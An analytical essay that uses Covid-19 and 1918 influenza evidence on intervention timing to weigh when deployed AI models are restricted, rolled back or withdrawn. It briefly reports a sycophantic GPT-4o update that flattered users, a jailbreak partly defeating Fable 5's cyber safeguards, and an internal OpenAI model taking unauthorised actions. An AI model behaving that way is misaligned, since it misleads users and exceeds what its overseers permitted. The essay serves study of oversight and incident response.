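# What evidence on epidemic intervention timing implies for pausing or rolling back AI models

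## How outbreaks grow and what it means to withdraw an AI model

Researchers who study the timing of epidemic interventions examine how an outbreak's size depends on when control measures begin, how much of the population they cover, and how long people follow them. Much of the recent evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments imposed similar measures at different points in their outbreaks. Most were non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures such as school closures, quarantines and lockdowns that don't involve drugs or vaccines.

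Governments and AI companies now face a decision that looks like the one about when to intervene in an epidemic. A company releases a model, many people start using it, and then someone discovers a dangerous use for it. The company or a regulator can limit the model, replace it with an older version or withdraw it, either at once or after weeks of checking. Whether the epidemic evidence applies to that choice depends on how far the two processes share a mechanism.

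### Growth, doubling and the reproduction number

People catch an infectious disease from others who already have it. While almost everyone is still susceptible (able to catch the disease), each infected person passes it on at roughly the same rate, so new infections rise in proportion to existing ones. The result is exponential growth:

cases at time t = initial cases × e^(rt)

Here e is the constant 2.718, t is the time in days and r is the growth rate, the proportional increase per day. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by r, or 0.693/r. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives this formula for two mosquito-borne viruses.

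Suppose ten people are infected and the number doubles every three days. Then r is 0.693/3, or 0.231 per day, so cases rise by about 26 per cent each day. After three weeks the number has doubled seven times, and 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 people are infected.

| Day | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |

Half of the final count appears in the last three days. A measure that stopped all growth on day 14 would hold the count at about 254, a fifth of the count if the same measure began on day 21. The week matters this much only because the doubling time is short. If cases doubled once a week, a seven-day delay would double the count.

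A three-day doubling time is realistic. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average (range 2.2 to 4.3) before restrictions took hold. Earlier studies had mostly estimated five to seven days. They also found that a measure's effect took at least nine days to show in the data, because people who test positive this week caught the virus earlier. In the United Kingdom, cases kept climbing at the old rate for nine days after the government told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, and rose about eightfold. A health ministry that acted on day 12 of the worked example, with 160 cases, could see reported cases reach 1,280 before it knew whether the measure had worked.

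The growth rate, r, measures how fast an outbreak grows or shrinks. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections caused by one infected person. In the simplest standard model, infected people transmit the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ, so r = β − γ and R = β/γ. When β equals γ, R is 1, r is 0, and the outbreak holds steady. It grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1.

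R alone doesn't determine how fast an outbreak grows. With a doubling time of three days, R is 2 if each infection takes three days to produce the next, and 4 if it takes six. Pellis and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.25 a day fitted values of R from 2 to 5, depending largely on how much transmission they assumed before symptoms. They regard the growth rate and the detection delay as often more informative than a precise R for deciding when to act.

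Exponential growth cannot last, because the disease runs out of people to infect. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, write the effective R as the starting value multiplied by S/N, the share of the population still susceptible. A disease that starts with an R of 4 therefore reaches the threshold of 1 when three-quarters of people are immune. Control measures instead lower R by cutting contacts, which leaves most people as susceptible as before.

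*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that R in England was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 midway through the first lockdown. By December, only about 22 per cent of people in London, the worst-hit region, had ever had the virus. That much immunity would have reduced R from 2.8 to about 2.2, still well above the threshold of 1 below which an epidemic shrinks. Changed behaviour was holding the epidemic down, so infections could rise again if people returned to their earlier habits.

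### How a counterfactual estimate is made

Epidemiologists can't rerun an epidemic, so they use models to estimate what would have happened had a measure come earlier, later or not at all. This is called a counterfactual estimate. Knock and colleagues built a transmission model of seven English regions and adjusted it until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and antibody surveys. They then moved the March 2020 lockdown a week earlier and a week later, ran the model again and compared the deaths. An Irish analysis, *Estimating time-dependent contact*, shifted its estimated contact levels seven and fourteen days earlier and held everything else constant.

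Much of the result comes from applying the worked example's arithmetic to better data. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* points out for Spain that if R is constant at the start, delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

Holding everything else constant is difficult. People stay at home out of fear as well as because the law requires it, and a model's estimate of the law's effect can easily include both. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested several methods on the same 500 American counties and concluded that models that leave out voluntary changes in behaviour tend to produce larger estimates of the effect of government interventions.

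Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, raised a related objection to the work of Knock and colleagues, whose model of England let the transmission rate change direction only at twelve set dates, most of them matching government announcements. Wood and Wit replaced the fixed dates with a flexible curve and reset two assumptions about how quickly the illness progresses. R then appeared to fall below 1 some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for counting the deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, and called such figures extrapolations, though they added that lockdowns may still have had an effect. The dispute is over which measure reversed the epidemic's growth and when. A given cut in transmission still achieves more if it comes several doublings sooner, but the dispute is a good reason to read any precise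 count of avoidable deaths with caution.

### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. A computer runs the model by loading the weights and calculating with them, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

The weights of a hosted model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, stay on computers belonging to the provider or a cloud partner. Users send in text and get text back, and the provider can stop answering. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as BLOOM or Llama-2, then copy them, run them privately and train them further. This further training, called fine-tuning, can remove safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, cites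 research in which fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples sometimes undid a model's safety training. A theft or leak can quickly turn a hosted model into an open-weight one.

The mildest action against a deployed model is a restriction, which limits access by user, country or type of request. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version, and helps only if that version lacks the fault. Withdrawal ends all access. In practice, a restriction can require a full withdrawal. In June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could comply only by disabling the model for every customer. Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that the model returned on 1 July.

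A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or releasing models. It is the most drastic step for a developer because it delays future products as well as present ones. A pause on its own does not affect people who are already misusing a released model.

None of these actions affects a copy that someone has already downloaded. A developer can delete the file from its website to prevent new downloads there, and a cloud company can refuse to run the model on its machines, but copies on private computers will keep working.

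### The deployment corrections framework

The first systematic account of these actions came from three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, started from the premise that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that users will find ways to make a released model more capable than its developer expected. Drawing on an earlier list of safety controls, they sorted the possible responses into five groups:

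- restrictions on particular users, either by blocking some or by admitting only an approved list
- limits on how often people can use the model
- limits on what it can do, such as filtering its outputs or preventing fine-tuning
- bans on particular uses, especially high-stakes ones
- shutdown, which runs from removal from the market to destroying the model, and can include a ban on redeployment until independent reviewers approve it

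They built a four-stage process around this list, using an approach adapted from cybersecurity. A developer prepares by setting triggers and fallback options, monitors the model in use, carries out the correction, and then repairs the model and restores service.

O'Brien and colleagues limited the framework to hosted models and wrote that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. One of their hypothetical scenarios shows why that limit matters even to a company that hosts all its models itself. Thieves leak the weights of one company's model, and people use the leaked copy to develop attacks that get past the filters on a second company's hosted model. The second company withdraws its model, obtains the leaked one, and trains better defences against it before restoring service, but the leaked model stays in circulation throughout.

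Later work has largely accepted the list. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopted it as one layer in a wider defence, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposed written playbooks for providers to cut off access or roll back to a version they know to be safe. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. The rating covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, and treated copies on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

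Rules for using the tools have come more slowly. An article in Tech Policy Press (late 2024) found no detailed plan for incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a company policy that did mention rollback and, "as a last resort", full removal from the market, but criticized it for not specifying what would trigger either. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, also found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. The conditions for resuming after a pause are just as unclear. The forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* describes a search for a solid account of what must be true before a paused developer resumes, which found mostly the phrase "reduced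 to an acceptable level".

There is even less evidence on whether these actions work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and used a language model to classify the reported responses. Restrictions, suspensions and rollbacks were common enough to need their own category. But the entries come from news articles, which record what organisations announced, and the study did not measure whether the harm fell. Epidemiologists have counterfactual estimates of the effects of lockdowns, though they dispute them, while few such estimates exist so far for AI withdrawals. This lack of evidence is much of the appeal of borrowing from epidemiology, but it also makes borrowing risky.

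### Three questions for any borrowed finding

A week's delay does so much harm in the worked example only because cases produce more cases. If a model contributes to harmful incidents at a steady rate of ten a day, a week's delay adds seventy incidents whether it comes early or late. Use of a new model may grow exponentially for a while as people recommend it to each other, and harm may rise with it. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can also pass from user to user. Analysts need evidence of growth in each situation before they apply a doubling time to it.

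An intervention has to reach whatever carries the harm. Lockdowns reduce contact between people, which is how a respiratory virus spreads. With AI, the carrier might be the hosted model, a downloaded copy of a different model, or attack software that someone has already written with the model's help. Switching off the hosted model addresses only the first. Reach can also be partial. Epidemiologists distinguish leaky measures, which lower everyone's risk at each exposure, from all-or-nothing measures, which protect some people completely and others not at all.

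An intervention may avert harm or only postpone it. Pellis and colleagues give the example of a disease with a starting R of 4, which control measures cut to 2. Cases then fall once more than half the population is immune. If the government lifts the measures before immunity reaches 75 per cent, cases grow again, a pattern known as rebound. The delay may still be very valuable if a vaccine arrives in the meantime. Withdrawing a model can likewise give software makers time to repair the flaws it was exposing. But if they don't repair them and a rival releases an equally capable model a month later, the withdrawal only delays the attacks by a month.

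## What a week's delay cost in measured epidemics

Suppose new infections grow at a rate r until control measures take effect on day T, and then shrink at a rate s. If I₀ people catch the disease on day 0, the daily count peaks at I₀e^(rT). Adding up the days on both sides of the peak gives the size of the whole wave:

total infections ≈ I₀ × e^(rT) × (1/r + 1/s)

If measures take effect d days sooner, T becomes T − d and nothing else changes, so the total shrinks by a factor of e^(rd). Measures that take effect a week earlier divide the total by 5 if cases double every three days, as in the earlier worked example, and by 2.6 if they double every five. Stricter measures raise s and make the wave smaller, but the proportion of the total avoided by acting a week earlier depends only on how fast the outbreak was growing beforehand.

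Starting restrictions earlier also shortens them, because daily cases begin to fall from a lower peak. If cases grow exponentially at rate r before restrictions and shrink at rate s under them, starting d days earlier cuts the time needed to fall to any chosen level by rd/s days. Outbreaks often shrink more slowly than they grew, so a week's head start can save several weeks of restrictions.

The formula assumes that growth would have continued at the same rate through the days in question, that people would have responded just as strongly to earlier measures, and that something keeps the outbreak shrinking until the wave is over. Critics of the published estimates have challenged each assumption.

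### England's first wave

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, came close to applying the formula directly. They divided the daily count of cases in England confirmed by hospital and public health laboratories between 3 March and 1 June 2020 into three periods of steady growth or decline. The count grew by about 21% a day until 20 to 23 March, then by 6% a day until the first week of April, and then fell by 4% a day. They attributed the first slowdown to the government's advice on social distancing, which took effect on 17 March, and the second to the lockdown, whose first full day was 24 March. They then simulated the epidemic 100,000 times with both measures starting a week earlier.

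In the estimate, moving the measures one week earlier cut confirmed cases by 1 June by 74 per cent, from about 158,000 to 41,000, a factor of 3.9. Moving them two weeks earlier cut cases by 93 per cent. Compounding daily growth of 21 per cent gives the same two percentages, because cases multiply by 3.8 in 7 days and by 14.4 in 14 days. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the early growth rate and on the assumption that the government's measures were what changed it.

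The lockdown could also have been about half as long, because daily cases would have fallen to their actual 1 June level after 35 days instead of 69. Cases had grown by 21 per cent a day but fell by only 4 per cent a day, so undoing one extra week of growth took about a month.

Knock and colleagues, who modelled care homes separately from the wider community, estimated a smaller effect. They put deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, at 48,600. In their model, locking down a week earlier divided that figure by 1.9, to 25,600, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range with a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, under the model) of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later multiplied the 48,600 deaths by 2.7, to 132,800, with an interval of 91,900 to 180,700.

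The simple formula would give the same factor in both directions. Part of the gap may be noise. With 48,600 held fixed, the credible intervals allow factors from 1.3 to 3.1 for the earlier lockdown and from 1.9 to 3.7 for the later one, so a factor of 2.5 would fit both. Growth that was already slowing before the lockdown can't explain the gap, because it would make the factor for the extra week of delay smaller than the factor for the week before it.

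Regional differences explain a little of the gap between the factors of 2.7 and 1.9. A week's delay raised deaths by 117 per cent in London, where the epidemic had started about two weeks earlier than in most of the country, and by 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire. When growth rates differ, a delay increases the fastest-growing regions' share of the national total. But two regions of equal size with those growth rates would give national factors of 2.8 for the delay and 2.7 for the head start, a much smaller gap.

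A more promising explanation is that some deaths hardly depended on the date of the lockdown. Care homes accounted for about 28 per cent of Covid-19 deaths by August, and Knock and colleagues estimated that infections there kept rising after the lockdown had reduced them elsewhere. If about 17,000 deaths would have happened whatever the date, and the rest changed by a factor of 3.7 for each week the lockdown moved, the results match all three published totals. This split is inferred from those totals, and others are possible if the growth rate varied. Still, 3.7 is close to the factor Arnold and colleagues found for confirmed cases.

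It would also explain much of the disagreement between the two studies about deaths. Arnold and colleagues multiplied cases by a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, so deaths fell by the same 74 per cent as cases, or about 34,000. They warned that the measures would probably have worked less well in care homes, where poor protective equipment and transfers from hospital were driving infections. They also changed the dates of both the March advice and the lockdown, while Knock and colleagues changed only the date of the lockdown.

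When the lockdown ended mattered less than when it began. Knock and colleagues estimated that extending it by two weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by 2 December (interval 1,100 to 14,100), compared with about 23,000 for starting it one week earlier. They cautioned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

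### The same calculation in China, the United States and Germany

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, simulated the spread of the virus within and between 340 Chinese cities, using the movements of smartphone users to estimate travel and contact. Acting one, two or three weeks earlier would have cut cases by 66, 86 or 95 per cent by the end of February 2020. For one week, the middle half of the simulations gave reductions of 50 to 82 per cent. Delays of the same lengths would have multiplied cases by 3, 7 or 18. Reductions of 66, 86 and 95 per cent mean dividing cases by about 3, 7 and 20, so acting earlier divides cases by nearly the same factor as an equal delay multiplies them, as the formula predicts.

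Delay also let the virus reach more places. In the simulations, the number of affected cities fell from 308 to 192 when interventions began one week earlier, and to 61 when they began three weeks earlier.

Pei and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to reported cases and deaths in US counties, then simulated the same response starting earlier. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, an expert review of that work, reports that starting one week earlier reduced modelled cases by 56.5 per cent and modelled deaths by 54 per cent (interval for deaths 43.6 to 63.8 per cent) as of 3 May 2020.

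| Study | Outcome | Start of measures | Change | Factor per week | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | England, confirmed cases | 1 week earlier | 74% fewer | 3.9 | 3.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues | England, deaths | 1 week earlier | 47% fewer | 1.9 | 7.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues | England, deaths | 1 week later | 173% more | 2.7 | 4.8 days |
| Pei and colleagues | United States, deaths | 1 week earlier | 54% fewer | 2.2 | 6.2 days |
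| Lai and colleagues | China, cases | 1 week earlier | 66% fewer | 2.9 | 4.5 days |
| Lai and colleagues | China, cases | 1 week later | 3 times as many | 3.0 | 4.4 days |

Other models give larger effects. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a second Chinese estimate, which put the epidemic at 40,991 cases if the measures had come five days earlier and 351,874 if they had come five days later, a factor of 4.5 per week. For Germany, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimates that each infected person at first passed on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day and recovered at a rate of 0.12. Cases therefore grew at a rate of 0.29 a day, which multiplies them by about four in five days.

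The reviewers at Johns Hopkins raised an objection to the American model that applies to most of these studies. In the model, government measures cause every change in people's behaviour, and an order issued a week earlier would have had the same effect. But fewer people had died by then, so the public might have been less willing to obey. This objection is weaker for a hosted AI model, because a provider can switch one off without first persuading its users that it is dangerous, though the provider may need alarming evidence before it acts.

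At the growth rates in the table, a government that spends a week gathering better evidence ends up with an outbreak roughly two to four times as large. Waiting can still be the right choice. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* cites research in which holding a measure in reserve while learning more about the disease sometimes gives the best expected result, but adds that a fast-growing epidemic leaves effectively no time to do so. An AI developer whose records show misuse at a steady, low level has more time to investigate than a health ministry had in March 2020.

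### The inquiry's 23,000 deaths and its critics

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made the estimate for England an official finding. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concluded that the government should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people in England would then have died by 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the figure came from 2021 modelling and amounted to 48 per cent of first-wave deaths.

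The number matches the difference between Knock and colleagues' estimates of 48,600 and 25,600 deaths. Their credible interval puts the number of deaths avoided at about 10,000 to 33,000, a range that the inquiry's summary leaves out. The inquiry's figure covers only the first wave. The inquiry did not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the United Kingdom's total pandemic deaths, which reached 227,000, and the BBC noted that too much else happened later for anyone to know whether it would have.

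David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University Business School, called the claim "simply not credible" in UnHerd (2025). He cited a meta-analysis, which pooled many studies and found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. He also cited a study in the journal *Health Economics* that found countries that locked down earlier had no fewer excess deaths, and Simon Wood's finding that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns. He added that Sweden never locked down and had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe, although modellers had predicted a catastrophe.

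An average effect of 3 per cent doesn't by itself refute a saving of 48 per cent. An average over many lockdowns can include ones that added little because the outbreak had already peaked or most people were already staying at home. The estimate for England concerns one lockdown, and the main dispute is whether infections were still growing fast at the time, as the model estimates.

Arnold and colleagues give the critics some support on that point. By their figures, daily growth had already fallen from 21 to 6 per cent before the lockdown showed any effect, and it later settled at minus 4 per cent, so more than half of the total slowdown came before the lockdown's effect. The first slowdown appeared in test results only three to six days after the advice of 17 March, whereas Pellis and colleagues found that a measure takes at least nine days to show in the data. Some of that slowdown therefore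 probably began before the advice, with the government's earlier request that people with symptoms isolate themselves, or with people's own decisions.

If so, an earlier legal order alone would have saved fewer lives than the inquiry's figure implies. But if the whole change in behaviour had come earlier, it would still have saved a great many, because by all accounts the virus was spreading quickly in early March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the voluntary restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. But it rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then they had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life.

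Comparisons between countries offer a test that doesn't rely on a transmission model. Fuller, Hakim and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigation Policies and COVID-19–Associated Mortality*, scored the strictness of the rules in 37 European countries from 0 to 100. They used each country's score on the day its death rate first reached 0.02 per 100,000 people, to compare countries at the same stage of their outbreaks. The United Kingdom had the lowest score, 16.7, and Serbia scored 100.

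Each extra point was associated with 0.55 fewer deaths per 100,000 people by the end of June (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.82), after Fuller and colleagues adjusted for age, wealth, population density, hospital beds and the date the outbreak arrived. They calculated that the United Kingdom would have had 22,776 fewer deaths with a score of 80. This is close to the inquiry's figure only by coincidence, because the calculation covers the whole United Kingdom and assumes far stricter rules on a given day. The study also found only an association. It had no measure of how well people followed the rules, and countries that acted early may have differed in other ways.

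Their result conflicts with the one Paton cites from *Health Economics*, which covered more of the world and counted excess deaths from all causes instead of recorded Covid deaths. A third comparison, *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, falls in between. Each day of delay in issuing an order made only a modest difference to how soon cases and deaths peaked, but they took much longer to peak in the regions that acted last. On balance the comparisons favour early action, but none is precise enough to distinguish a weekly factor of 1.5 from one of 3.

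### American cities in 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic gives a cruder comparison over a longer period. American cities closed schools, banned gatherings and isolated patients at different stages of their outbreaks, and historians can compare those dates with death records.

EHS Today's *Pandemic Flu Studies* (2007) reported on two such analyses, one by Hatchett and colleagues. Cities that imposed several measures within a few days of their first cases had peak weekly death rates up to 50 per cent lower than cities that waited a few weeks. Total deaths were also lower, but by less. *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* cites an estimate by Bootsma and Ferguson that the measures cut total deaths by 10 to 30 per cent.

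The formula, which implies equal reductions in the peak and the total, applies only if something keeps the outbreak shrinking until the end, and the American measures usually didn't last that long. Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical interventions implemented by US cities during the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic*, found that the most common combination, closing schools while banning gatherings, lasted a median of four weeks. A city that lifted its measures after a month still had many people who could catch the disease, so some of the deaths it had avoided at the peak came later.

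Markel and colleagues compared 43 cities over 24 weeks, in which influenza and pneumonia killed 115,340 more people than usual. Cities that acted later tended to have higher peaks (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more deaths in total (0.37). These correlations account for only about a tenth to a seventh of the variation in the cities' rankings.

They also reported a much stronger correlation of −0.74 between how long a city took to respond and the time until its deaths peaked. But they counted the time to the peak from the day the city acted. A city that acted a week earlier would have a week longer until its peak even if its measures did nothing, so part of this correlation results from how they counted the time.

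The historian John Barry disputed the dates used in the analysis, which ranked New York as the earliest city to act and Chicago as tied for third. Both cities had relatively mild epidemics. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), Barry argued that New York never imposed the quarantine on which its early date was based. Every report of it traced back to Royal Copeland, the city's health commissioner, who had told the *New York Times* about it on the day neighbouring Jersey City announced a real one. The health department's records are detailed enough to include the number of laboratory flasks it washed, but they don't mention a quarantine. Neither do the talks Copeland and his deputy gave to the city's doctors about their response.

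In Chicago, the early action was a state ban on public funerals and an order for teachers to inspect their pupils. The city closed its theatres and dance halls three weeks later, on the day deaths peaked, and kept its schools and churches open throughout.

Markel and colleagues replied with newspaper and journal reports of the New York quarantine, and pointed out that Barry's own book had described one. Barry answered that he had relied on the same reports and had since found them wrong. He checked only two of the 43 cities, and he stressed that the errors don't disprove the value of early action. But two cities can matter in a sample this small. If both had the tenth-lowest total death rate, moving them from among the first to respond to among the last would cut the correlation between response time and total deaths from 0.37 to about 0.2, which could easily be chance. Barry also suggested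 another reason for the two cities' mild autumn epidemics. Both had a wave of influenza that spring, which may have left some residents immune.

Even with the right dates, the comparison can't show what the measures did. Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, concluded that people also cut their contacts on their own when deaths were high. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* proposes that isolation saved lives mainly by keeping influenza patients away from the bacteria that caused fatal pneumonia, while influenza itself spread much as before. In CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic*, a sceptic complained that nobody will ever know what people really did. Hatchett replied that "what matters is the outcome", whether it came from the rules or from private caution. That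 is a fair answer for a mayor who wants to know whether acting early goes with fewer deaths, but it is less useful for applying the lesson to a different kind of threat, where whether the same action works depends on the mechanism.

### Delays that recur with every patient

A late lockdown is a single delay, but other delays recur with every patient: the time it takes for symptoms to appear, for the patient to see a doctor, for the test result to arrive, and for officials to reach the people the patient has met. These delays can determine whether an outbreak shrinks at all.

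Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out why. They used the symbol θ for the share of transmission that happens before a patient has symptoms, or from people who never develop any. If health workers isolate a proportion ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number falls from its starting value R to:

R × (1 − ε + εθ)

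With perfect isolation (ε = 1), this becomes R × θ. The outbreak then shrinks only if θ is below 1/R, meaning that each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person before falling ill. Fraser and colleagues estimated R and θ for four diseases.

| Disease | R at the start | Share of transmission before symptoms (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | under 20% |
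| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30 to 50% |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80% |

SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, was the easiest to control, because patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill. HIV spreads less readily than smallpox but is much harder to contain by isolating patients, because most transmission happens years before symptoms appear.

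Delay raises θ, the share of transmission that happens before isolation. When a patient waits two days before going to hospital, any infections during those two days add to that share. If a disease has an R of 3 and a θ of 10 per cent, prompt and perfect isolation brings R down to 0.3, and the outbreak collapses. If slow testing raises θ to 40 per cent, the same policy brings R down only to 1.2, and the outbreak keeps growing. A lockdown that begins a week late faces a bigger outbreak but can still reverse it, whereas a few days' delay in isolating each patient can leave a policy unable to reverse an outbreak of any size.

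Tracing a patient's contacts can make up for some of this delay, because officials can quarantine infected contacts before they fall ill. Where isolation was more than 90 per cent effective, Fraser and colleagues found that tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four. But tracing takes time, and influenza produces symptoms in only about two days, so they judged tracing probably unfeasible for it. Kretzschmar and colleagues (2020) later modelled how delays in testing and in tracing each reduce the benefit for Covid-19.

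A provider of a hosted AI model faces a similar problem when it bans users for misusing the model. The equivalent of θ is the share of the harm that those users make possible before the provider identifies them. A ban can stop someone who needs the model's help for weeks, but it does little about someone who gets what they need in the first hour, even if the provider reads its alerts quickly.

China's experience in early 2020 suggests that detecting cases sooner can substantially limit an epidemic. The average time from a patient's first symptoms to laboratory confirmation fell from 12 days at the start of the outbreak to 3 days in early February. Lai and colleagues estimated that early detection and isolation reduced cases fivefold by the end of that month, while cutting contacts between people reduced them 2.6-fold. They also estimated that without the cut in contacts, the epidemic would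 eventually have resumed its exponential growth. The fivefold figure may be too high. Johns Hopkins' review, *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, points out that the model assumed patients infected nobody once the authorities had found them.

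## How quickly deployed models have been withdrawn, and what waiting costs

With a dangerous AI model, as with an outbreak, something goes wrong, someone notices, someone decides to act, and the action takes effect. In March 2020, detection caused much of the delay for health officials, because new infections took more than a week to show up in tests. In the AI cases with published times, switching a model off took a day or less. The longer delays came before anyone decided to act, or after the model was off, while a company and a government worked out whether it could return.

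### The 18-day removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards could have given anyone with an account the same capability.

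Researchers at Amazon then found a partial way past them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called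 the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the national security concern, so the public knows the government's reasoning mainly through Anthropic. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak. It complied and objected on the same day. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would halt essentially all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models,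 but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the claim more fully. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's prompts and access to the same models could check it. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

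On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (GovCon Wire, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). His statement doesn't establish whether the original alarm was justified.

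Anthropic shut off Fable 5 the same day the order arrived, when the model had been on the market for three days. Users went without it for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June. Deciding whether to restore the model took up nearly all the time in this case.

### OpenAI's rollback, pauses and cancelled release

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took longer to carry out but left no gap in service. On 24 and 25 April the company updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to the timeline OpenAI published on 2 May, staff watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the update had failed. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

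The faulty version was therefore in use for four or five days. But the first warning came before the release, when some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests and a small user trial looked good.

OpenAI's interventions in 2026 mostly concerned models that the public couldn't yet use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. While a limited group of staff were trying it out, the model took actions they hadn't authorised, of a kind that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks without a serious breach of the new safeguards.

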